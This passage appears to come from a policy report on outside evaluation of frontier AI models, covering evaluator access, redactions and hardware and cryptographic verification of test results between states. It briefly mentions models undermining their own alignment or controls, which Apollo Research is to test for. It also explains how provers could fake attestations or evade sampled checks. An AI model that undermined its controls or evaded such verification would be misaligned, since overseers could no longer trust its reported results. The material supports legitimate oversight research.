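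An honest evaluator can still be a security risk. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Attackers who broke into an evaluator with AL3 access to several laboratories could do far more damage.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, tried to map these risks in May 2026. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three online workshops and individual consultations, with 39 experts in all. The participants included evaluators, security specialists, officials and staff of the leading laboratories. The framework has seven categories of risk:

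- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that persists after it should have ended

Hurel and colleagues then use a matrix to rate how severe each risk is for six types of access, from simple queries to training data and computing infrastructure. For each category of risk, they list technical, procedural and contractual measures and assign each one to the developer, the evaluator or both. The measures apply familiar security principles: giving people only the access they need, ending it on a fixed date, and planning as if somebody will break in. Hurel and colleagues also call for shared names for the levels of access. These are needed because "white-box" access in the RUSI framework includes training data and development documents, which Charnock and colleagues count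 separately as information.

Google supported the project and has an interest in the terms on which outsiders examine its models. Hurel and colleagues say that their views are not necessarily Google's and that they aim to make more testing possible. But the matrix rates only the dangers of granting access and leaves out what a tester might miss without access, so a developer could use it to justify a refusal. The severity ratings are also only indicative, because they come from workshop discussions rather than counts of actual leaks.

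The framework covers private evaluators and independent researchers, not government regulators. Some of its measures would be much less effective between states. A company can sue an evaluator that breaks a confidentiality agreement, but it has little hope of recovering its weights from a foreign intelligence service. Testing between states would therefore have to rely more on measures that prevent the tester from obtaining the weights.

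### METR's place inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR what it calls employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute these redactions in public without revealing the redacted material.

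Anthropic is developing three tiers of access and publication rights for its evaluators. In the lowest tier, an evaluator does a narrow investigation and needs approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. An evaluator in the middle tier receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it can challenge. METR is in the top tier, which has similar publication rights and much wider access.

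Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also sets a standard of independence under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. This standard is hard to meet in full. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and METR acknowledges that the companies it has worked with have given it access to their models and tokens for using them. METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. Funding on that scale should make it easier to refuse bad terms, but evaluators still depend on companies for access to unreleased models.

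### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September. The scheme that followed, announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, is narrower. Each of the four organisations has its own subject:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run.
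- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe each organization's terms in some detail. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports further limits on Apollo's access.

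| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks |
| Scope | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams can see | Agreed models, periods and questions | A handful of models, selected evaluations, past transcripts and safety documents |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and model design | Information it holds back for security, trade secrets or technical reasons | Any further access that Transluce requests |
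| Veto over conclusions | None | None, but restrictions on using what staff say | None for released models; no publication about internal-only models |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined; METR can dispute them publicly | Confidential evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Trade secrets and other non-public information |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A short delay is sensible when a report describes a flaw that an attacker could use before OpenAI fixes it. A delay that lasts past a model's release does more harm, because customers and governments would make decisions without knowing about the finding.

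The rules on conversations are stricter than the table suggests. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may report the refusal. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts the assessors, they must involve the company before any substantive discussion. An employee who thinks managers are ignoring a problem is unlikely to raise it that way. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that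 it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Its announced access to the models is close to what Charnock and colleagues call AL1, because it can query the models and read their reasoning, but it receives much more information than the minimum. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, and OpenAI's independent safety committee will get the unredacted findings.

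Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but an assessor that might receive another such offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the potential buyer, whatever its staff intend.

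### What redactions do to a report

METR has worked under several sets of rules in 2026, and how much the public could read has varied widely. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers a spring exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. During the summer, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood were not free to disclose what OpenAI had redacted from the summary.

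In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up research at the company. METR had begun the study before the embedded arrangement and kept the two separate. It could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was able to disclose this and to include a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

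Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them, arguing that explaining what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the very risk METR was studying. This is a serious argument for hiding methods but a weaker one for hiding the size of an effect, though a measurement can sometimes reveal the method behind it. Outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic's redactions were appropriate without seeing the redacted material.

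A partial remedy is to let someone outside the company check the redactions, as a judge may read a secret document to decide whether it should stay secret. OpenAI's safety committee could do some of this checking for Transluce's findings, but a foreign government would be unlikely to accept it as neutral because it belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

### Britain's access to American models

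AISI depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models, and in September 2026 goodwill no longer seemed to be enough to secure it. News reports claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the American government had reviewed them. In a letter published the same month, AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

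In October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and working with the American government and the developers. The Indian Express notes that he did not list all the models, and that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access.

AISI's letter is good evidence that it lacked access to one important model for a time. It doesn't establish that the White House had asked for this, because Anthropic could have restricted the model for its own reasons. The interruption seems to have been short, because AISI's October study of its July incident included Mythos 5.1, and AISI later tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before release. This doesn't show what conditions, if any, the American government attached to that access.

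Even a short interruption matters if it covers the weeks before a release, when a finding can still change what the developer does. Britain is about as well placed as any foreign country, because it is a close ally, its institute has a large budget, and the developers value its work. Narayan said a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A country on worse terms with Washington could expect less access or none.

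### What a foreign government can conclude from a summary

A government without access has to rely on what others publish. It can conclude from a summary that a named organisation examined certain models and reached a certain view, but it can't recalculate the result or apply a different threshold to the data.

METR was able to compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had "not yet" sped up its research by a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean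 1.3.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A foreign government with only Anthropic's public version would have had little reason to suspect that they had crossed it.

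Findings that embarrass a company are usually easier to believe, since neither the company nor an evaluator that depends on it gains from inventing them. But it isn't always obvious which findings those are. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, and some investors may have welcomed the news.

When a summary is reassuring, the foreign government also has to consider that the tester might be under pressure from its own government. Suppose the foreign government thinks there is a 30% chance that the summary would have been reassuring whatever the tester found. With the earlier starting figures, a dangerous model would then get a reassuring summary 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44% of the time, and the summary would lower the probability of danger from 50% to about 31%. If the foreign government's own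 testers then examined the model, with the same 80% chance of finding a danger, and found nothing, the probability would fall to about 8%. This assumes that the two teams would not tend to miss the same things.

A government can run that second test itself if the model's weights are published, although it won't see the developer's internal documents. To test the closed American models, it needs the company's consent, and the September reports suggest it may also need Washington's.

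## Proving by hardware or cryptography that a test was run as reported

A company or state might agree more readily to a foreign test if it didn't have to show anyone its model. The tester also needs to keep its questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model to answer them. Protected hardware and cryptographic proofs can keep some or all of this information secret and still produce a score that both sides can check. A simpler option is to repeat part of the test on a computer that both sides trust.

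### What the prover has to show

Suppose two states agree not to put into service any model that solves more than 20% of a set of 1,000 hacking problems. The verifier wrote the problems and keeps them secret. The prover reports that its new model solved 120 of them, or 12%. To accept that figure, the verifier needs evidence on five points:

- The answers came from the model that the prover named.
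- The model received the verifier's 1,000 problems, unaltered.
- The agreed program posed and graded them, with the agreed settings.
- The program really produced the score of 12%.
- The prover didn't run the test several times and drop the unfavourable results.

Most methods begin with a hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. A prover that publishes the hash of its weights therefore commits to that model. It can't switch to another model later without the change showing, yet the hash doesn't reveal the weights. The verifier can commit to its problems in the same way, but it should add a long random string before hashing them. Otherwise, the prover could guess a problem and check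 the guess against the hash.

A hash shows only which file somebody has chosen. The verifier still needs something to connect that file with the score of 12%.

### Running the test inside a protected machine

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, can make that connection. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and holds a signing key that the machine's owner should be unable to extract. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a complete procedure and built a prototype. The invented test would go like this:

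1. The two states agree on the software that will start the enclave. Anyone can inspect it and compute its hash.
2. The enclave starts and creates a public key, which others can use to encrypt messages to it, and a private key, which never leaves it. The processor signs an attestation containing the hash of the software and the public key.
3. Each state checks the signature with the chip maker's public key and compares the hash with that of the agreed software. The prover then encrypts its weights for the enclave, and the verifier encrypts its problems and grading program.
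4. The enclave decrypts and hashes what it has received, and runs the test in an inner sandbox so that neither side's code can interfere with the measurements.
5. The enclave releases the score with a second attestation, which ties it to the hashes of the model, the problems and the grading program.
6. The attestation goes into a public log, and the enclave shuts down.

Each new enclave has a new key, so the prover can't start another run until the verifier encrypts the problems again. The verifier therefore knows how many runs took place. The published procedure doesn't protect against replay, in which somebody makes the machine repeat an earlier step. A real system would need to add that protection.

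Releasing only the score protects the model well, because a number between 0 and 1,000 carries about 10 bits of information, far too little to leak the weights. But releasing only the score can also hide mistakes in the test. In the prototype, the model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, and 57.4% when the researchers left out answers that the program couldn't read, which implies that about one answer in ten was unreadable. An authentic attestation of the lower score would therefore understate the model's knowledge.

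In a test for dangerous capabilities, that kind of error favours the prover, so the two states should first try the whole procedure on a public model. They could also have the enclave release the number of unreadable answers and technical failures, which would reveal very little about the model.

### What an enclave costs

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small public model, in an Amazon enclave without a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for an ordinary GPU. At the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost, relative to the GPU, of using the same type of processor without an enclave. The enclave itself only about doubled the cost, so most of the increase came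 from the lack of a GPU.

Newer hardware has removed much of this overhead. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) combines a protected Intel processor with NVIDIA's H100, a GPU that has its own protected mode. The system can attest to a model's training, its evaluation or a conversation with it, and the attestations add less than 11% overhead to common operations.

*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes what its researchers believe was the first such test to protect both one organisation's advanced commercial model and another's private questions. The participants included Google, Singapore's AI safety institute and MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate safety benchmark. They ran some of AILuminate's private prompts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside a protected H100. This shows that a test can go ahead even when each side has secrets to protect from the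 other. But the machine was in Google's cloud, so the model's owner also had physical access to the hardware.

The enclave's memory is also limited, so Schnabl and colleagues compressed Llama's weights to 4 bits each to make the model fit. The compressed model scored 51.4% on the knowledge test, compared with 58.9% on the GPU at higher precision and with different settings. Their procedure can attest that a compressed model came from a particular original, and they suggest that a developer could test the compressed version and deploy the full one. That seems unwise for a test of dangerous capabilities, because compression may lower the score and the attestation can't prove that the two versions behave alike.

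### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier rely on mathematics instead of trusting the chip. It works because checking a calculation can take much less computation than doing it.

Most of the work in a language model is multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the prover says that multiplying W by X gives Y, and each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a random column of numbers, r, and check whether

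Y × r = W × (X × r).

This takes only about three million multiplications. If Y is wrong anywhere, a random r is very unlikely to satisfy the equation.

This check requires the verifier to know W, which contains the prover's secret weights. Zero-knowledge systems instead use related random checks on numbers that the prover has committed to but not revealed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the prover expresses the model's whole calculation as equations, commits to every intermediate value, and answers random challenges that a false calculation would almost certainly fail. For operations that are awkward to write as equations, the prover shows that each input and output appears in a table of correct pairs.

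Creating such a proof takes a lot of computation and memory. AI chips work with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while proofs may need numbers about 256 bits long. The prover also has to account for intermediate values that can take up far more memory than the model.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied these proofs to test results in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. In their method, the developer runs the test normally, then creates a proof for each answer. Each proof includes the hash of the weights, so anyone can check that the same model produced all the answers. The developer can publish the proofs together, or use another proof to show that the overall score is correct without revealing individual answers.

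The most demanding model tested was nanoGPT, a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters (weights). Proving one token took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte file. Proving a 100-token answer one token at a time would take more than three days. The prover can give its answers immediately and prove them later, or prove many tokens in parallel on separate machines, but neither reduces the total work.

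### From tiny models to large ones

Proofs have improved greatly since then. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed the zkLLM system on a 7-billion-parameter model. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, proved whole answers from smaller models. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, reached 70 billion parameters by proving only part of the calculation. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* examines figures that the start-up Attestable published in August 2026 for a 31-billion-parameter model.

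| System | Model and parameters | What it proved | Proving speed | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 | One token | 46 minutes | 2.7 seconds |
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion | One pass through the model | 6.5 minutes | 2.4 seconds |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | A whole answer | 174 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | A whole answer | 86 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
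| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | Text of up to 16,000 tokens | 53 tokens a second | 0.2 to 0.6 seconds |
| Lim and Yong | Llama-2, 70 billion | 5 of 163 parts of one run | 21 minutes | 46 seconds |

These speeds were measured on different computers under different conditions, so comparing them directly doesn't measure progress. Attestable's speed would be a remarkable advance, but noze points out that the company hasn't named its proof system or published the total proving time. Until it does, outsiders can't judge whether a dishonest prover could create a false proof.

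For some tests, these systems are already fast enough. Xia and colleagues report that zkLLM takes 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. If each of the 1,000 hacking problems were a multiple-choice question of that length, one GPU would prove all the answers in a little over nine days, and a hundred GPUs in about two hours.

An agent test is much harder to prove. At the same rate of 0.39 seconds per token, one GPU would take about 15 months to prove a run of 100 million tokens, the most that AISI has allowed in some cyber tests. Leading models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered zero-knowledge proofs of a model's output, and concluded that proofs for the most advanced models still need research and development.

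Lim and Yong's method reduces the work by proving only a sample of the calculation. The prover first commits to the values at the boundaries between all 163 parts. It then proves the two parts that contain the input and the answer, plus three drawn at random from the other 161. If one of those 161 parts is false, an audit has a 3/161, or 1.9%, chance of catching it. The verifier would need 160 independent audits of the same deception for a 95% chance of catching it.

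The random choice of which parts to check must come from outside, after the prover has submitted its only set of commitments. Otherwise, a prover could work out which parts will be chosen and keep changing its false values until the draw misses them. Lim and Yong found that one attempt on GPT-2 took 12.5 milliseconds. Even if each draw had a 90% chance of selecting a false value, the prover would need only about ten attempts on average, or an eighth of a second. Lim and Yong's prototype also doesn't hide everything about the weights, so its proofs aren't yet zero-knowledge.

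### What the proof leaves out

With a zero-knowledge proof, the prover still sees the verifier's test problems, because it has to run its model on them. The verifier can wait to reveal them until the prover has committed to the model's weights, which stops the prover from training that model on them. But the verifier will then need new problems for the next model.

The prover could also try different random settings privately and submit proofs only for the answers it likes. To prevent this, the two states should fix all the settings in advance, including the source of any random choices, and count a missing proof as a breach of the test rules.

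The model's calculation is only part of a test of an agent. A proof of that calculation can show that the model issued a certain command after reading a certain message, but not that the simulated network sent the message. The prover would have to prove the network's behaviour too, or the verifier would have to trust whoever ran the network. An enclave with enough memory can contain both the model and the simulated network.

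Proof systems also usually require a model that uses whole numbers or a fixed number of decimal places. Lim and Yong compared such a version with the ordinary one and found that the two chose the same next token at about 85% of positions in a test text. If the differences were independent from one token to the next, the two versions would agree on all of a 20-token answer only about 4% of the time. Answers with different wording may still get the same score, but the two states should measure the difference before treating the versions as the same model.

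Some proof systems rely on secret numbers that somebody generates during setup and must then destroy. Anyone who kept them might be able to create false proofs. Rival states would want to generate them jointly, so that no participant knew them all, or choose a system that doesn't need them.

### Repeating part of the computation

Re-running a calculation to check it avoids the extra computation needed to produce a cryptographic proof. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests doing this in a data centre that both sides trust to keep the work secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes using small groups of computers that both sides can physically secure. The prover commits to all its results, the verifier randomly chooses some, and the shared computers check whether the declared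 model reproduces them.

Suppose the prover replaced 30 of the model's 1,000 answers with worse ones to lower its score. A random sample of 100 answers would have a 96% chance of including at least one replacement. If the prover replaced only one answer, the chance would be 10%. Sampling is therefore likely to reveal a large distortion of the score but would probably miss a single hidden success, which may matter most when testing for a dangerous capability.

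If the shared machine can handle all 1,000 problems, running the whole test there makes more sense. The verifier can then load the problems directly, and the prover never sees them. Sampling is more useful when the original computation is too large to repeat, as with a long agent test or months of ordinary use.

*Hawkeye* (2026) explains that an honest re-run may still give slightly different numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions matters. If a machine keeps only three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. Different chips and programs add in different orders, and a small difference in the result can change the model's next word. A dishonest prover could blame rounding for a change it made on purpose.

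*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that most of these differences are predictable. Runs gave identical results when they used the same type of chip, software versions, number format, division of work between chips, and number of requests processed together. Only the number of requests normally changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per pass through the model. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduced the calculations of four types of NVIDIA GPU on ordinary processors. Some compressed models remained unpredictable because their software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

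Approximate checks can help when an exact match is impossible. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses the same random seed for the original run and the re-run, so the two should produce nearly the same tokens if the original was reported honestly. It distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. *TOPLOC* compares compact fingerprints of a model's internal values, and detected every change of model, prompt or precision in its tests. A prover might still find a smaller change that passes, so two states should prefer an exact match where possible.

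### Comparing the methods on the same test

Here is how each method would apply to the 1,000 hacking problems and the reported score of 12%.

| | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof | Re-running a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier learns | The agreed program gave this score with these weights and problems | These weights produce the stated answers, and the answers give this score | The sampled answers are genuine, so large distortions elsewhere are unlikely |
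| Does the prover see the problems? | No | Yes | Yes, if it ran the original test |
| Does the verifier see the weights? | No | No, though the proof may reveal the model's general design | No, if the shared machine keeps them secret |
| How to prevent dropped runs | The verifier supplies the problems separately for each run | Fix all settings in advance and require a proof of every answer | The prover commits to every answer before the verifier chooses the sample |
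| What both sides must trust | The chip maker, the enclave's software and the physical security of the machine | The mathematics, the proof software and sometimes the setup | The shared machine and the people guarding it |
| Main cost | Small with a protected GPU, if the model fits | Minutes of proving for each pass of a mid-sized model | A secure shared machine and time to repeat the sample |

The enclave seems the best choice for a test between companies, because it is the cheapest way to protect both sides' secrets. It is a weaker choice for tests between rival states, because one of them may have both the machine and a strong reason to break into it.

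### Why physical access matters more between states

Today's protected chips mainly defend against software attacks, and someone who has the machine in a laboratory may be able to defeat the protection. According to noze, NVIDIA says the H100's protected mode does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude such attacks. Schnabl and colleagues rely on encrypted memory to stop an attacker with physical access, which seems too optimistic if the attacker is a government.

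The secret most at risk depends on who holds the machine. If the prover holds it, a successful attack could reveal the verifier's test problems. If the attack exposed the signing key, the prover could also sign any score it liked, and the false attestation would look exactly like a real one. If the verifier holds the machine, a successful attack could reveal the prover's model weights.

Two companies can reduce these risks by renting an enclave from a cloud provider that has no stake in the result. A company caught attacking it could face a lawsuit and lose customers, and the attack might cost more than a better score is worth. But a state can assign a specialist laboratory to the attack for years, keep the work secret and ignore a foreign court. It may also gain far more from hiding a military advantage than a company would from hiding a bad test result. Scher and Thiergart think existing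 AI chips may not be secure enough against such an opponent.

Trusting the chip's maker is another problem, because the maker is usually based in one of the countries involved. China might suspect that the US government could make an American company sign a false attestation or build a hidden weakness into a chip. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for chip-based verification, and recommend developing openly published security designs that many experts have examined.

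Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several makers. Suppose there are three, and each has an independent 10% chance of being broken. If the verifier accepts only a score that all three attest to, the chance that the prover can fake it is 0.1%. But each enclave holds both the secret model and the secret test problems, so the chance that at least one enclave leaks them rises from 10% to 27%.

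Zero-knowledge proofs avoid much of this problem, since owning the computer doesn't help a prover create a false proof. The other option is a jointly guarded machine. Guards must stay with it from delivery until the test ends, and preferably until both sides have watched someone erase or destroy its memory.

### Checking that the tested model is the one in use

All of these methods can authenticate a bad test as easily as a good one. They also can't by themselves show that the model that scored 12% is the one in service. The hash from the test can help if the verifier can check it again at deployment.

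In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the deployed model also runs in an enclave. The enclave retrieves the test record from the public log, computes the hash of the weights it has loaded, and stops if that hash differs from the one in the record. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the model and its test score. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a similar, existing commercial service from Microsoft. It publishes which versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions are approved to run in the service's enclaves.

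With zero-knowledge proofs, the verifier can challenge the prover to show that an answer came from weights with the tested hash. South and colleagues suggest choosing answers at random, because proving every answer would take too much computation. If the prover secretly used another model for 2% of its answers, 150 random challenges would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) also saves work by having the developer commit to the weights once, when it publishes the model, and reuse that commitment in later audits. For each audit, the developer has to make new commitments only to the model's intermediate values.

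Random challenges work only if the verifier can see or sample the model's answers, as it can with a public chatbot but not with a model on an undeclared computer.

A hash of the weights doesn't identify the whole system under test, so the prover should also hash the settings, tools, instructions and safeguards. A matching hash also doesn't show that the model is as capable as its size suggests. Xia and colleagues warn that a provider can choose weights that make a large model do only the work of a much smaller one, and the proof will still be valid. A prover could submit such a model for testing, but it would then have to deploy the same weak model for the hashes to match.

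In other ways, matching hashes is too strict, because correcting a minor fault changes the hash as completely as replacing the model does, and developers update models often. The two states would need to agree which changes require a new test. A sensible rule might require the full test after any change to the weights or tools, and a shorter one after a change to the instructions. The prover would publish the new hash before each update so that the verifier could tell an announced correction from an unexplained substitution.

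## When test results could show that a state is complying

Matching hashes can show that the deployed model is the one that scored 12% on the hacking problems. Whether that score is evidence of compliance depends on what the two states agreed to.

### Computing limits and behaviour rules

Some proposed agreements limit the computing power used for AI. A clause might read, "No party shall train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations." A verifier can check this from the number of chips, without testing a model's behaviour. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach the limit. A data centre of that size that has run for only 100 days can't have broken the rule by itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty of this kind. The United States and China would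 each run a verification effort, and the draft borrows wording from older arms treaties that forbade interference with the other side's satellites and other remote sensing.

A behaviour rule concerns what a model does or can do. An example is "No party shall put a model into service if it solves more than 20% of the agreed hacking problems." Baker and colleagues suggest a rule requiring developers to test how much frontier models increase access to weapons of mass destruction. If the risk looked unmanageable, the developer would have to reduce it and test again before large-scale deployment. A stricter rule would forbid a state from possessing a model with a stated ability, even inside a laboratory. That is much harder to verify, because outsiders have nothing to examine if the model is unreleased.

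Computing limits are easier to check than behaviour rules, but they only indirectly restrict the abilities that the states care about. If better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a training run at the legal limit will produce abilities that once took eight times as much computing. A behaviour rule avoids this problem because the tests measure the ability itself.

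The United States and China already have procedures that a test-before-release rule could build on. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes how American officials use export controls to decide which models reach the public. China reviews AI services for forbidden content before launch, and MacCarthy thinks it could easily adapt that review to safety. *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, in The Indian Express, reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to open a dialogue on AI, and that the United States proposed a way for them to notify each other of certain security incidents. Neither the dialogue nor the proposal commits either country to testing models.

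### The argument for relying on tests

Suppose all of a state's declared models pass the agreed tests. To conclude that the state is complying with a behaviour rule, the verifier needs five premises:

1. The states have agreed on a property that a test can measure.
2. The prover has declared every model that the rule covers.
3. The model that the testers examined is the one in use.
4. The test brought out the model's real behaviour.
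5. The reported result is authentic.

The states would also want two practical conditions to hold, or they would have little reason to agree to the tests:

6. Both sides' secrets stay safe.
7. Any finding comes early enough to act on.

Tests are better at exposing a breach than at showing compliance, because the first requires fewer assumptions. If a model in service really scored 35%, the state has broken the rule, whether or not it is hiding other models.

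### A property that both states can measure

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts how experts built a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted. The paper argues that AI has no equivalent, meaning no method that detects a harmful outcome before it happens.

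A treaty could avoid the words "harmful outcome" and base its rule on a test score instead. The share of 1,000 hacking problems that a model solves is as definite as a neutron count. But the neutron count identified the banned missile, while the score is only indirect evidence of whether the model could take over a real network. Baker and colleagues say that even a perfectly verified score needs a separate argument that the rule serves its purpose, and they don't offer one.

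The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, makes the more basic objection that applying arms control's "count-and-cap verification logic" to a general-purpose technology is a category error. This is a good argument against counting AI systems as if they were warheads, but a weaker one against a rule that covers only one of a model's abilities.

The states also have to allow for chance. A model that would solve 18% of all such problems has about a 5% chance of scoring above 20% on a random 1,000 of them. The states could agree that a score above 20% leads to an investigation but only a score above 23% counts as a breach. A model exactly at the 20% limit would then score above 23% less than 1% of the time.

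### Models that nobody declares

A test can't reveal a model that the prover never mentioned. Baker and colleagues divide the verification of large AI projects into four tasks:

- confirm that the declared models and outputs were produced in the declared way
- confirm that they have the required properties
- account for the computing done in known data centres
- make sure that there are no hidden data centres

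Behavioural tests help only to check whether a model has the required properties. The other verification tasks depend mainly on monitoring computers, because advanced chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories and are easier to track than a model's weights, which fit on a few disk drives.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. With today's technology, inspectors could count chips and install cameras. Servers in known places could also estimate a chip's approximate location from how quickly it responds, but somebody who extracted the chip's private key could fake the response.

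Once the verifier knows where the chips are, it can check what they did. In 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours of computing. If the operator can show what the chips did for 7 million of those hours, the remaining 200,000 are enough for about 3 × 10²³ operations. At that rate, the unexplained computing would take 29 years to add up to 10²⁶ operations. But the operator's explanation may be hard to check. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run accurately declared as 10²⁵ operations may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator could falsely claim such repetition and use the extra computing for another model.

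*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data going in and out of a group of chips. The records would be raw evidence for such accounts, but they would not show whether the declared work obeyed the rules. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to limit what the chips can do, by placing them in groups of 128 with fast connections within each group and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry a model's written answers but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a model across many groups.

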